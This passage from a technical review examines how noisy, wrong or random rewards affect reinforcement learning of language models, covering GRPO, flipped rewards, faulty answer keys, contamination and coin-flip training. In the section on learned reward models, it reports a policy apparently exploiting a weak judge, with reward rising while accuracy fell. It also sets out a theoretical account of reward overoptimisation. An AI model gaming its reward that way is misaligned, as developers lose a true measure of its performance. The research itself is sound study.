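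Altered answers may be easier to recognise as wrong than a model's own mistakes, so the method could underestimate the FPR. The number of examples needed also grows with 1/J². By their formula, estimating J to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 450 correct and 450 wrong answers at a J of 0.7, but about 22,000 of each at a J of 0.1. Still, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that misjudged rates only rescale the update, so using a rough estimate is much like using a roughly chosen learning rate.

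### What the KL penalty and clipping contribute

If the factor 1/J mattered in these runs, it may have done so by weakening the KL penalty. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis, too, a penalty makes noisy training settle at a lower accuracy than clean training, though still above the starting model's. Either the correction or multiplying the penalty by J would remove this loss of accuracy.

But their formula predicts a large loss only when the penalty is strong. For a starting accuracy of 50% and the heaviest noise in the table, it gives a final accuracy of about 88% with a β of 0.1, compared with almost 100% for clean rewards. With a β of 0.01, the loss is too small to measure. (The formula assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy, which real updates don't.)

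The lack of clipping accounts for another part of the losses. El Mansouri and colleagues left clipping out of their main experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, a short additional experiment that restored it raised the noisy baseline by about six points. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping stabilises training but does not replace the correction, which still helped when clipping was on.

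Clipping can only restrain updates, so it can't make up for a weak average update. The six points it recovered were therefore probably lost to excessive random movement, not to delay. Many training setups clip by default, and the same error rates would probably do less harm there than the table suggests.

### A higher learning rate and a longer run

More steps or larger steps can make up for a delay, but larger steps add more random movement. A run with 1/J times as many steps as a clean run accumulates about 1/√J times as much random movement. Multiplying the learning rate by 1/J instead restores the average progress in the original number of steps, but multiplies the random movement by about 1/J. When J is 0.1, the random movement grows by a factor of about 3 with the longer run and about 10 with the higher learning rate.

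The results for Qwen3-0.6B fit this. After the correction, the model was still 2.6 points behind clean training at a J of 0.8, and the gap widened steadily as J fell, reaching 18 points at a J of 0.1. If the correction restored the length of the average update, the noise must have done more than slow the training. But if the runs used Adam, the optimiser would have cancelled most of the factor 1/J, and the corrected runs could still have been learning more slowly than the clean one.

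Training without correction, but with the learning rate multiplied by 1/J and the KL penalty by J, would help separate these explanations. It should match the corrected Dr. GRPO runs under plain gradient ascent. Under Adam, the higher learning rate would lengthen the steps, which the correction cannot do, so a better score than the corrected runs would suggest that those runs were still delayed.

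## Errors tied to a question instead of a single response

Corrections based on error rates assume that errors occur independently for each response. When an error applies to a whole question, as with a wrong answer key, it doesn't average out across responses to that question. The model can then learn the right answer to that question only if what it learns from other questions carries over.

### What one draw per question changes

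If a researcher flips each response's reward with probability f, every question has a J of 1 − 2f. Suppose the researcher instead picks a fraction f of the questions and flips every reward on them. On those questions the verifier accepts all wrong responses and rejects all correct ones, so the FPR and the FNR are both 1 and J is −1. J is 1 on the remaining questions, so the average over all questions is again 1 − 2f.

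Errors tied to a question and errors tied to a single response can look the same on average, but they affect individual questions differently. An update on one question partly teaches habits that help elsewhere, such as checking a calculation or stating a final answer, and partly raises the probability of a particular answer to that question. The general part adds up across questions. With 40% of questions flipped, 60 out of 100 push it the right way and 40 push it the wrong way, which leaves a net push of 20 in the right direction. But on a flipped question, the specific part always favours wrong answers, and only the general lessons from other questions work against it.

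The number of passes through the data also matters. If the researcher redraws the flips on every pass, a question flipped on one pass will probably be correct on the next, so even the effects specific to that question average out. If the flips are fixed, every pass trains the model on the same errors.

| Error | When the draw happens | J on an affected question | Effect of more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
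| Flip per response, at rate f | For every response | 1 − 2f | Mistakes average out |
| Flip per question, redrawn | Each time the question comes up | −1 on that occasion | Mistakes average out |
| Flip per question, fixed | Once | −1 | Mistakes add up |
| Wrong answer key | Once | Between −1 and 0 | Mistakes add up if the model gives the listed answer |
| Learned reward model | Once, when developers fit it | Differs between questions | Mistakes add up |

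A wrong answer key is milder than a flip. The verifier rejects every correct response, so the FNR is 1, but it accepts only the wrong responses that match the key. J is therefore minus the share of wrong responses that give the listed answer. If 30% of them do, J is −0.3. If none do, J is 0, no response gets any reward, and the question has no effect on the model. J can fall during training, because rewarding the listed answer makes it more common.

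### Flipping 40% of the questions

In their experiment with question-wise flips, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, using batches of 128, four responses per question and no KL penalty. Their curves cover 150 steps, or at most 19,200 questions, about a third of the set. The model probably saw no question twice, so it made no difference whether the flips were fixed or redrawn. The experiment therefore tests only whether the model can still learn general lessons despite the flips.

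With 40% flips, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of about 72%, compared with about 76% with clean rewards. At lower flip rates, final scores were comparable to the clean run's. At 50%, where correct and incorrect updates cancel out, training collapsed. Results on two harder benchmarks, GPQA and AIME 2024, followed a similar pattern but fluctuated more, and the run with 20% flips peaked above the clean run.

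Lv and colleagues infer that wrong responses must contain useful reasoning, because rewarding so many of them did little harm. That may be true, but the harm could also have been small because the rewards were still correct on 60% of questions when the other 40% were flipped.

Their explanation is more useful for understanding the speed of learning. An average J of 0.2 should make the average update one fifth as strong, yet they describe rapid convergence. A second experiment suggests why. They rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", and never checked its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as responses grew too long to reach an answer within the length limit. So the model achieved about nine tenths of the clean run's improvement without any information about correctness. Most of what the noisy run learned may have been this general style of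 reasoning, which would leave less than six points of accuracy for better rewards to add.

Lv and colleagues report that a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did poorly even with clean rewards and tolerated little noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although an average J of 0.4 should only slow learning. Unlucky batches cannot explain the collapse, because at that rate the chance that more than half of the 128 questions in a step are flipped is less than one in a million.

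A low success rate is a more likely cause. If a model solves 5% of its questions and the researcher flips the rewards on 30% of them, about 89% of the accepted responses are wrong. PPO makes this worse than GRPO would, because it does not compare responses within a group. When all four responses to a flipped question are wrong, PPO can reinforce all four, whereas GRPO leaves the model unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 5%, but it improved quickly, so it spent less time at a low success rate than a slower learner would.

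*Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that a model's tolerance for faulty rewards depends on how well the model already fits the task. Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing from them in mathematics but improved on simpler tasks that suited it, and Qwen2.5-7B did not benefit from them on difficult logic problems.

### Why separate flips did more damage

Lv and colleagues flipped rewards by question, rather than by response, because they considered it the harder test. Plesner and colleagues compared the two and found that flipping by response did more damage.

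Gupta and Joshi trained on 374 MBPP problems, with 48 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. Over 260 steps each problem came up about 33 times, and they redrew the noise every time. In their main experiments, they used a single random draw per group of responses to decide whether to invert all of its test results. They report a loss of at most two points for flip rates up to 15%. The expanded set of runs is slightly more favourable. Averaged over two late evaluations, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean score of 0.890 at rates up to 20%, and lost 2.0 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

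Beyond 30%, the losses grew quickly. The best score fell by 8.3 points at 40% and by 30.1 points at 50%. Chance is part of the reason. With 48 groups per step and a flip rate of 40%, more than half of the groups are inverted in about 6% of steps, and the general lessons of such a step can point the wrong way. (At 50% the model still improved on its starting score. The researchers never flipped a penalty for responses without a proper block of code, so the reward still taught the model the required format.)

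They then compared four ways of applying noise at a rate of 10%. They flipped either a single test result or all three together, for either one response or the whole group.

| What one toss flips | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All tests, whole group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
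| One test, whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| All tests, one response | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| One test, one response | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Noise shared by the group lowered the best score by at most 1.4 points, while separate noise lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but separate noise did more harm in both models.

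The average reward is the same in all four cases, so its formula cannot explain the order. The difference arises within the group. A shared flip turns each reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. Plesner and colleagues show that the average advantage is then exactly 1 − 2f times the clean one, even with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Separate flips can reorder the responses and increase the standard deviation on questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

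Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves a question 90% of the time. In groups of 16 responses, flipping all the rewards together with 10% probability leaves 80% of the average gap between correct and wrong responses, while flipping each reward separately at the same rate leaves about 68%.

Groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong probably matter more, because only separate flips cause updates on them. If the model solves a question 98% of the time, a perfect verifier gives mixed rewards in 28% of groups of 16. Shared flips leave that figure unchanged, but separate flips raise it to 86%. In a typical extra update, one correct response is rejected and gets an advantage of −3.87. Qwen3 8B solved most of its problems by the end of training, so groups whose responses were all correct must have been common.

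Further runs by Plesner and colleagues, which used two tosses per group, one for false negatives and one for false positives, support this explanation. If only one of them takes effect, all the rewards in the group become equal and the group has no influence. With an FNR of 50% and an FPR of 5%, this happens to half of the groups, while 47.5% keep their correct rewards and 2.5% have them inverted. The best score was 0.896, almost the same as with clean rewards. This was a single run, but it suggests that losing half of the groups does little harm if nearly all the others have correct rewards.

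The only advantage of separate flips is that their errors average out within each group. With thousands of groups and a flip rate of 10%, this helps little, and the extra updates on solved questions outweigh it. PPO lacks GRPO's protection for uniform groups, so which kind of error does more harm could differ in the setup that Lv and colleagues used.

None of these runs tests an error that stays the same for a given problem. Plesner and colleagues redrew their flips about 33 times per problem and say that their experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

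### How real errors cluster

Real verifiers make errors that are partly shared across responses to the same question. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured how strongly the errors of rule-based verifiers cluster. Xin sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 24,998 mathematics questions and estimated the correlation between errors on responses to the same question. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors are independent, and 1 would mean that the verifier misjudges either all eight responses or none.

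The estimate was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.56. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent responses:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

Eight judgments in one group therefore give about as much information about the verifier's average error rate as 1.7 independent judgments would. The formula does not measure how much the model can learn from the group. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a smaller preliminary sample gave a correlation of 0.66.

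The correlation varied widely with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. Responses to the same question tend to share a form, so a checker that cannot parse that form fails on all of them.

Xin warns that differences in difficulty could explain part of the correlation. A checker can only wrongly reject a correct response, so even random false negatives are concentrated on questions the model can solve. But if a checker had no false positives and rejected every correct response with the same probability, the correlation could not exceed that probability. To reach 0.53, it would have to reject more than half of all correct responses. So either the checkers were that strict or their error rates differed between questions.

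Clustered rejections are less harmful than flipped questions. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct. When such a checker cannot read an answer form, it rejects the correct responses along with the wrong ones, and every reward in the group is 0. J is then 0 instead of −1, so the model learns nothing from the group rather than learning something false. The harm is greater when a group contains several answer forms and the checker can read only some of them, because training then favours the forms it can read.

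Xin also recalculated the advantages under four configurations of the checker. Changing the configuration reversed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups. This suggests that the choice between rule-based checkers makes little difference to the signs, but the comparison would not reveal mistakes that all four configurations share.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key misleads the model only if the model ever gives the listed answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. An active label rewards a specific mistake, while an inactive one leaves every response in the group without a reward.

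#### Labels that the model never produces

Yang and colleagues created inactive labels by replacing correct answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. The model scored 24.8% before training. After training, it scored 44.5% when 10% of the labels were inactive, 38.7% when 30% were and 36.1% when 50% were.

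Losing half of the labels thus did considerable harm, even though those labels taught the model nothing false. A 50% noise rate leaves only 400 of the 800 problems to learn from, and more passes through those 400 may not make up for the missing ones. This loss differs from the delay that random errors cause, because the reward never identifies a correct response to the affected questions. Training on just the 400 correctly labelled problems would show whether the smaller set explains the whole drop. Plesner and colleagues also made the rewards uninformative in half of their groups, with little harm, but they redrew the noise, so every problem gave useful rewards at some point.

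In practice, the two kinds of label are not sharply separated. Yang and colleagues define an inactive label as one that the model has exactly zero probability of producing, but a language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero. If each response has a 1% chance of matching the label, about 8% of groups of eight contain a match, and GRPO reinforces that match as strongly as it would a rare correct answer.

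#### When lessons carry over

Yang and colleagues also observed that what the model learned on some questions carried over to others. They trained it with wrong labels on half of the problems and tracked how often its most common answer was correct. Early in training, this share rose about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Later, it kept rising on the correctly labelled problems but fell behind on the others.

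They derive a condition for the early stage. Correct answers gain on wrong labels if the share of wrongly labelled questions is below

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. The factor γ measures how much an update towards the correct answer on a correctly labelled question also helps on a wrongly labelled one. If the advantages are equally large, the model tolerates up to 50% wrong labels when γ is 1, but only 20% when γ is 0.25. With inactive labels, G_n is zero and ρ_c is 1, so the correct answers gain as long as some labels are right.

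The condition fits the contrast between Qwen and Llama, because a model that transfers less from one question to another should fail at a lower noise rate. But nobody measured γ for those two models, and the formula describes wrong labels, not flipped rewards. It also assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label.

Yang and colleagues use the early agreement to repair labels. When the model's most common answer to a question stays the same and becomes more frequent, they replace the given label with that answer. With 50% inactive labels, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%, about the same as with only 10% wrong labels. The repair depends on the same assumption as the theorem, and it cannot correct a wrong label that is also the model's most common answer.

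#### Labels taken from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026) studied labels of this harder kind in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They started from a dataset that Shao and colleagues built in 2025 from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained entirely on such labels came within 5% of one trained on correct labels, and others cited this result as evidence of robustness.

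Many of the "wrong" labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had not matched an equivalent form of the answer. Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem, used a symbolic checker to compare the labels with those lists, and had GPT-5 review the labels that did not match. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. They then inspected 100 examples by hand and found no errors by the GPT-5 judge, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

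Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the verified wrong labels. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. A model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box matched the model trained on wrong labels or beat it by up to 5.6 points. Zhu and Kang chose three passes over the data after finding that more passes brought no further improvement, so more training would not have closed the gap with correct labels.

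J was 0 or below on every question in this run, so applying the sign rule to each question separately predicts that the model would get worse. But on a single attempt, it did slightly better than the untrained model. It must have learned some general lessons even from wrong answers, since a rewarded response also had to present its answer in a form the checker could read. The specific lessons were harmful, and with several attempts per problem, the trained model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one.

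During training, the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from correct ones. The wrong labels were answers it already tended to give, so many of these questions probably did not meet the condition in Yang and colleagues' theorem that the correct answer must start ahead. The model's responses also became less varied, and they were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than after clean training. Zhu and Kang describe this as a loop of confirmation bias, in which training rewards the model for errors it already tends to make.

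They also tried labels that had nothing to do with the problem, such as a random integer between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though these labels look inactive and J should be close to 0. This may be because the labels were not quite inactive. GRPO magnifies a rare accidental match, and the data contained no correct labels to counteract the resulting updates.

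Accuracy dropped by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. They call noisy data "destructive" in their title, which fits the runs with random labels but is too strong for a loss of 1.5 points.

#### Five attempts at a remedy

Zhu and Kang then tested whether five variants of GRPO, intended as improvements, could compensate for 50% wrong labels. Dr. GRPO and the forward correction change how the algorithm computes or weights the update, while TIS, DAPO and SAPO change clipping, sampling or both. No variant beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels.

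The forward correction failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rates. It applies one false negative rate to all questions, but here the rate was 0 on half of them and 1 on the other half. An algorithm could undo the damage only if it knew which questions had wrong labels, and an overall error rate does not contain that information.

#### Errors made by people

Zhu and Kang repeated the comparison with mistakes that human annotators had made. They used BIRD, a dataset for Text2SQL, the task of translating plain-language questions into database queries. The reward depended on whether the model's query returned the same result as the reference query. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%).

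They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original data and the corrected version for ten passes each. On a separately corrected test set, the models trained on the original data scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The forward correction did not help consistently, and the models that used it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data.

These losses are serious but much smaller than the error rate might suggest. If 62% of the questions had had their rewards flipped, the average J would be −0.24 and the models should have unlearned the task. A faulty reference query does less harm than a flip because it may return a result that the model never reproduces, which only wastes the example, and it may sometimes return the same result as the correct query. Still, the reference queries stayed the same for all ten passes, so their errors could not average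 out as redrawn flips do.

### Learned reward models

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a reward model on human judgments and use it to score responses. The people judging make random mistakes, and two of them may disagree about the same response. But once trained, the reward model gives a response the same score every time, so its mistakes repeat even if the human mistakes were random.

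Fitting a reward model averages out much of the randomness in the ratings when there are many similar examples, but it cannot do so for rare features. Suppose a phrase has no effect on quality and appears in 20 rated responses, each with an even chance of a favourable rating. The chance of at least 14 favourable ratings is about 6%. Among 1,000 such phrases, about 58 would reach that count by luck. A reward model could learn to favour them, and the model being trained would then get a lasting bonus for using them, even though the rating errors were independent.

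Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such errors can make training fail even if they are unrelated to quality. They treat the score as true quality plus an error, and assume that training maximises the score under a KL penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and gaining no true quality.

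When errors are heavy-tailed, the model can gain a huge score by giving a little more probability to very rare responses. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t². A policy that produces an error above a million in one response out of 10,000 raises the average score by at least about 100, with a KL divergence of less than 0.002. If errors follow a bell curve instead, responses with such large errors are so improbable that the KL penalty outweighs the gain. In theory, optimisation improves true quality when errors are light-tailed like these and independent of quality.

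The theorem concerns scores without an upper limit, so it does not apply directly to a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. El Mansouri and colleagues converted their reward models' continuous scores to 0 or 1 by accepting every response with a positive score. This rules out extreme errors, but the same response still gets the same error every time. The reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs also rejected 23.3% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.24. Random errors at those rates would slow training without misdirecting it. But this reward model always accepts the same wrong programs, so its J is a poor guide to which programs training will favour.

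Lv and colleagues tested reward models of different accuracy on open-ended questions. They saved one reward model at three stages of its training, when it agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, and used each version to train Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' responses to 200 questions. The model trained with the 85% version had a net advantage of 4% over the one trained with the 75% version, which could be chance with 200 comparisons, and about 25% over the one trained with the 65% version.

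If the disagreements were random and equally common in both directions, the three versions would have a J of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The large gap at the end of training might then reflect only slower learning, since training lasted just 200 steps. But the less accurate versions also gave responses more similar scores, with a variance of 0.067 at 65% accuracy and 0.194 at 85%. Lv and colleagues say they could not separate this effect from the effect of accuracy.

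Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether a program would pass. They set it to always give its most probable verdict, so it largely repeated the same mistakes. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.704 at step 39 and fell to 0.652 by the end, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues consider this consistent with a model exploiting its judge, although one run with each judge is not enough to establish what caused the decline.

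## What training does when the reward carries no information

A coin-flip verifier has a J of 0, so the average update is zero and training should not change the model in any particular direction. Rad and colleagues' run with a J of 0 gained only 0.6 points, as expected. But in another experiment, coin-flip rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

### The coin-flip experiment

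In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems. They changed only the reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
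| Incorrect | A most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The gain from random rewards can't come from most of the rewarded responses being correct. GRPO compares responses within a group, and when rewards are random, if most rewarded responses are correct, most penalised ones are too. Rewarding responses with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, instead of 50%, led to gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds. At 0%, the model did not change.

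Gains were smaller on AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, only the correct reward added more than 4.5 points.

Spurious rewards nearly always failed outside the Qwen family. Two OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved markedly only with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse.

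### A habit that training can strengthen

Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. It does this in 65% of its answers, although nothing runs the code and the model has to make up the output. The table shows how code relates to accuracy on MATH-500 before any training. For the last column, Shao and colleagues forced each answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python.

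| Model | Accuracy | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Accuracy when forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | – | 36.8% | 15.2% |

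(One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the first model's accuracy without code, but only the 28.0% in its text fits the overall score.)

Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, this shift would have lifted the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. More code would not have helped OLMo2-7B-SFT, because its answers with code were worse and it already used code almost every time.

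Much of the gain was available without training. Forcing the model to start with Python added 15 points. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group found an irrelevant prompt that added 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training on coin-flip rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the baseline scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official figures, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a better prompt.

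### How clipping can favour common answers

A habit can explain why the score rose, but not why random rewards strengthened the habit. Clipping is one possible reason. GRPO often makes several updates from the same batch of responses, and clipping limits how far they go. With the usual limit of 20%, a rewarded response stops contributing once its probability is 20% higher than when the model sampled it. A penalised response stops contributing once its probability is 20% lower. (Implementations apply the limit to each word or word fragment, but the logic is the same.)

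Suppose a model can answer a question in only two ways, one with 90% probability and the other with 10%, and a coin flip determines each reward.

1. At first, neither answer has reached a limit. Rewards and penalties push equally hard in opposite directions, so the average push is zero.
2. By chance, some updates make the rare answer more common. Once it passes 12%, its rewarded copies stop contributing, but its penalised copies still push it down. The average push now favours the common answer.
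3. The common answer has no upper limit in practice, because 20% above 90% would be 108%. It does have a lower limit. If it falls below 72%, its penalised copies stop contributing and its rewarded copies push it back up.
4. The rare answer has a lower limit too, at 8%, and below that the average push favours the rare answer. But random movement reaches 12% more easily than 8%. In terms of the scores that the model converts into probabilities, the first takes a shift of about 0.20 and the second about 0.25.

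On balance, training makes the common answer more likely. The argument for a zero average update depends on a reward and a penalty having equal and opposite effects, which they don't have under clipping.

Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping. They either switched it off or chose batch sizes that allowed only one update per batch, so that no probability could have moved before the update. The model gained about 21 points and used more code with clipping, but they found no robust improvement over 650 steps without it, although single runs rose or fell by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but gave clipping as the explanation in their revised abstract of February 2026.

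Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same model. RLOO and REBEL, two methods that follow the policy gradient without clipping, left its accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. Under random rewards, GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not. The toy result supports the claim that GRPO is biased towards common answers. The two language-model runs support it less well, since a rise in one and a fall in the other could be chance.

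Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip training using Shao and colleagues' settings and found nearly the opposite. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping could decline. Clipping was active in at most 0.2% of cases. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that the correction is too small to teach the model anything.

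The correction's small size doesn't rule out an effect from clipping, because under coin-flip rewards the unclipped part averages zero and the correction may not. A steady push one seventeenth as large as the random ones would exceed their accumulated effect after about 290 (17²) independent updates. The training runs are better evidence against clipping than the size comparison is, but both groups found that results without clipping vary a lot between runs, so a handful of runs could easily support either conclusion.

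### Test problems the model may have seen

The gain might also come from memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

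Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a generator of new arithmetic problems, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, explains the success of spurious rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the similar hypothesis that such rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

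The AIME results fit this. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025, and random rewards helped much more on the 2024 set. But each set has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points.

Besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in requiring long, exact calculations, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with these. The failure of random rewards on RandomCalculation therefore doesn't show that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory rather than a better way of answering. Like the code habit, contamination is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain why coin-flip rewards would make a model recall more.

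Wu and colleagues also report a simpler problem. The official chat template, fixed text placed around each question, considerably lowered the untrained model's score. Training on spurious rewards mostly brought the score back to the untrained model's score without the template.

### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the task. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, though Shao and colleagues had reported slow gains for that model. On harder training problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving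 much, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training.

To explain the pattern, they calculate how much advantage correct responses lose when a coin replaces a perfect verifier. In a group of G responses with n correct ones, the average loss is

n(G − n) / G

The formula treats strong and weak models alike, so it doesn't support their argument that strong models lose less and are therefore more likely to improve. In a group of 16, the loss is 3 whether 12 responses are correct or 4. This loss equals the total advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the correct responses, so on average nothing remains to learn from. The variance has the same shape, which may explain why very accurate models have smoother training curves, but not why their accuracy rises.

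The Llama result shows that the effect extends beyond Qwen models, but it does not rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues note that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

### Same responses, same coin flips, different models

In a later study, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate some of these explanations using two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier version is from the end of pre-training on general text, and the later one is from shortly after the start of mid-training, when the developers added more curated and task-focused data. They collected responses from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same responses and rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs of 500 updates, tested on synthetic grade-school problems.

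| Source of responses | Version trained | Before training | Best run | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later version gained more from identical training data, so the number of correct responses that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference. This weakens Chen and colleagues' account. Because the problems were synthetic, leaked test answers can't be the whole explanation either, though familiarity with this type of problem could still matter.

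The best runs overstate the typical gain. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 on average. Gains were more widespread in the last row, where the 15 runs other than the best gained almost 12 points on average.

Random updates can raise average accuracy even when they don't favor any direction on average. Suppose a useful habit appears in 12% of responses, and an update is equally likely to raise or lower its log-odds by 2. Its frequency becomes either 50% or 2%, for an average of 26%. This could explain some of the gains in models that start with low accuracy. It can't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to use more code, because that model already used code in more than half of its responses, and the same calculation predicts an average decline for habits that start above 50%.

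In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step, the score of a later OLMo-2 version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random text contained no problem to solve or remember, so training in the successful runs must have strengthened a general way of answering that the instruction triggered.

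These experiments varied the model and the prompt but not the clipping, so they don't show which part of the algorithm makes answers improve when rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi also treat the mechanism as an open question.

### What a gain under noisy rewards can show

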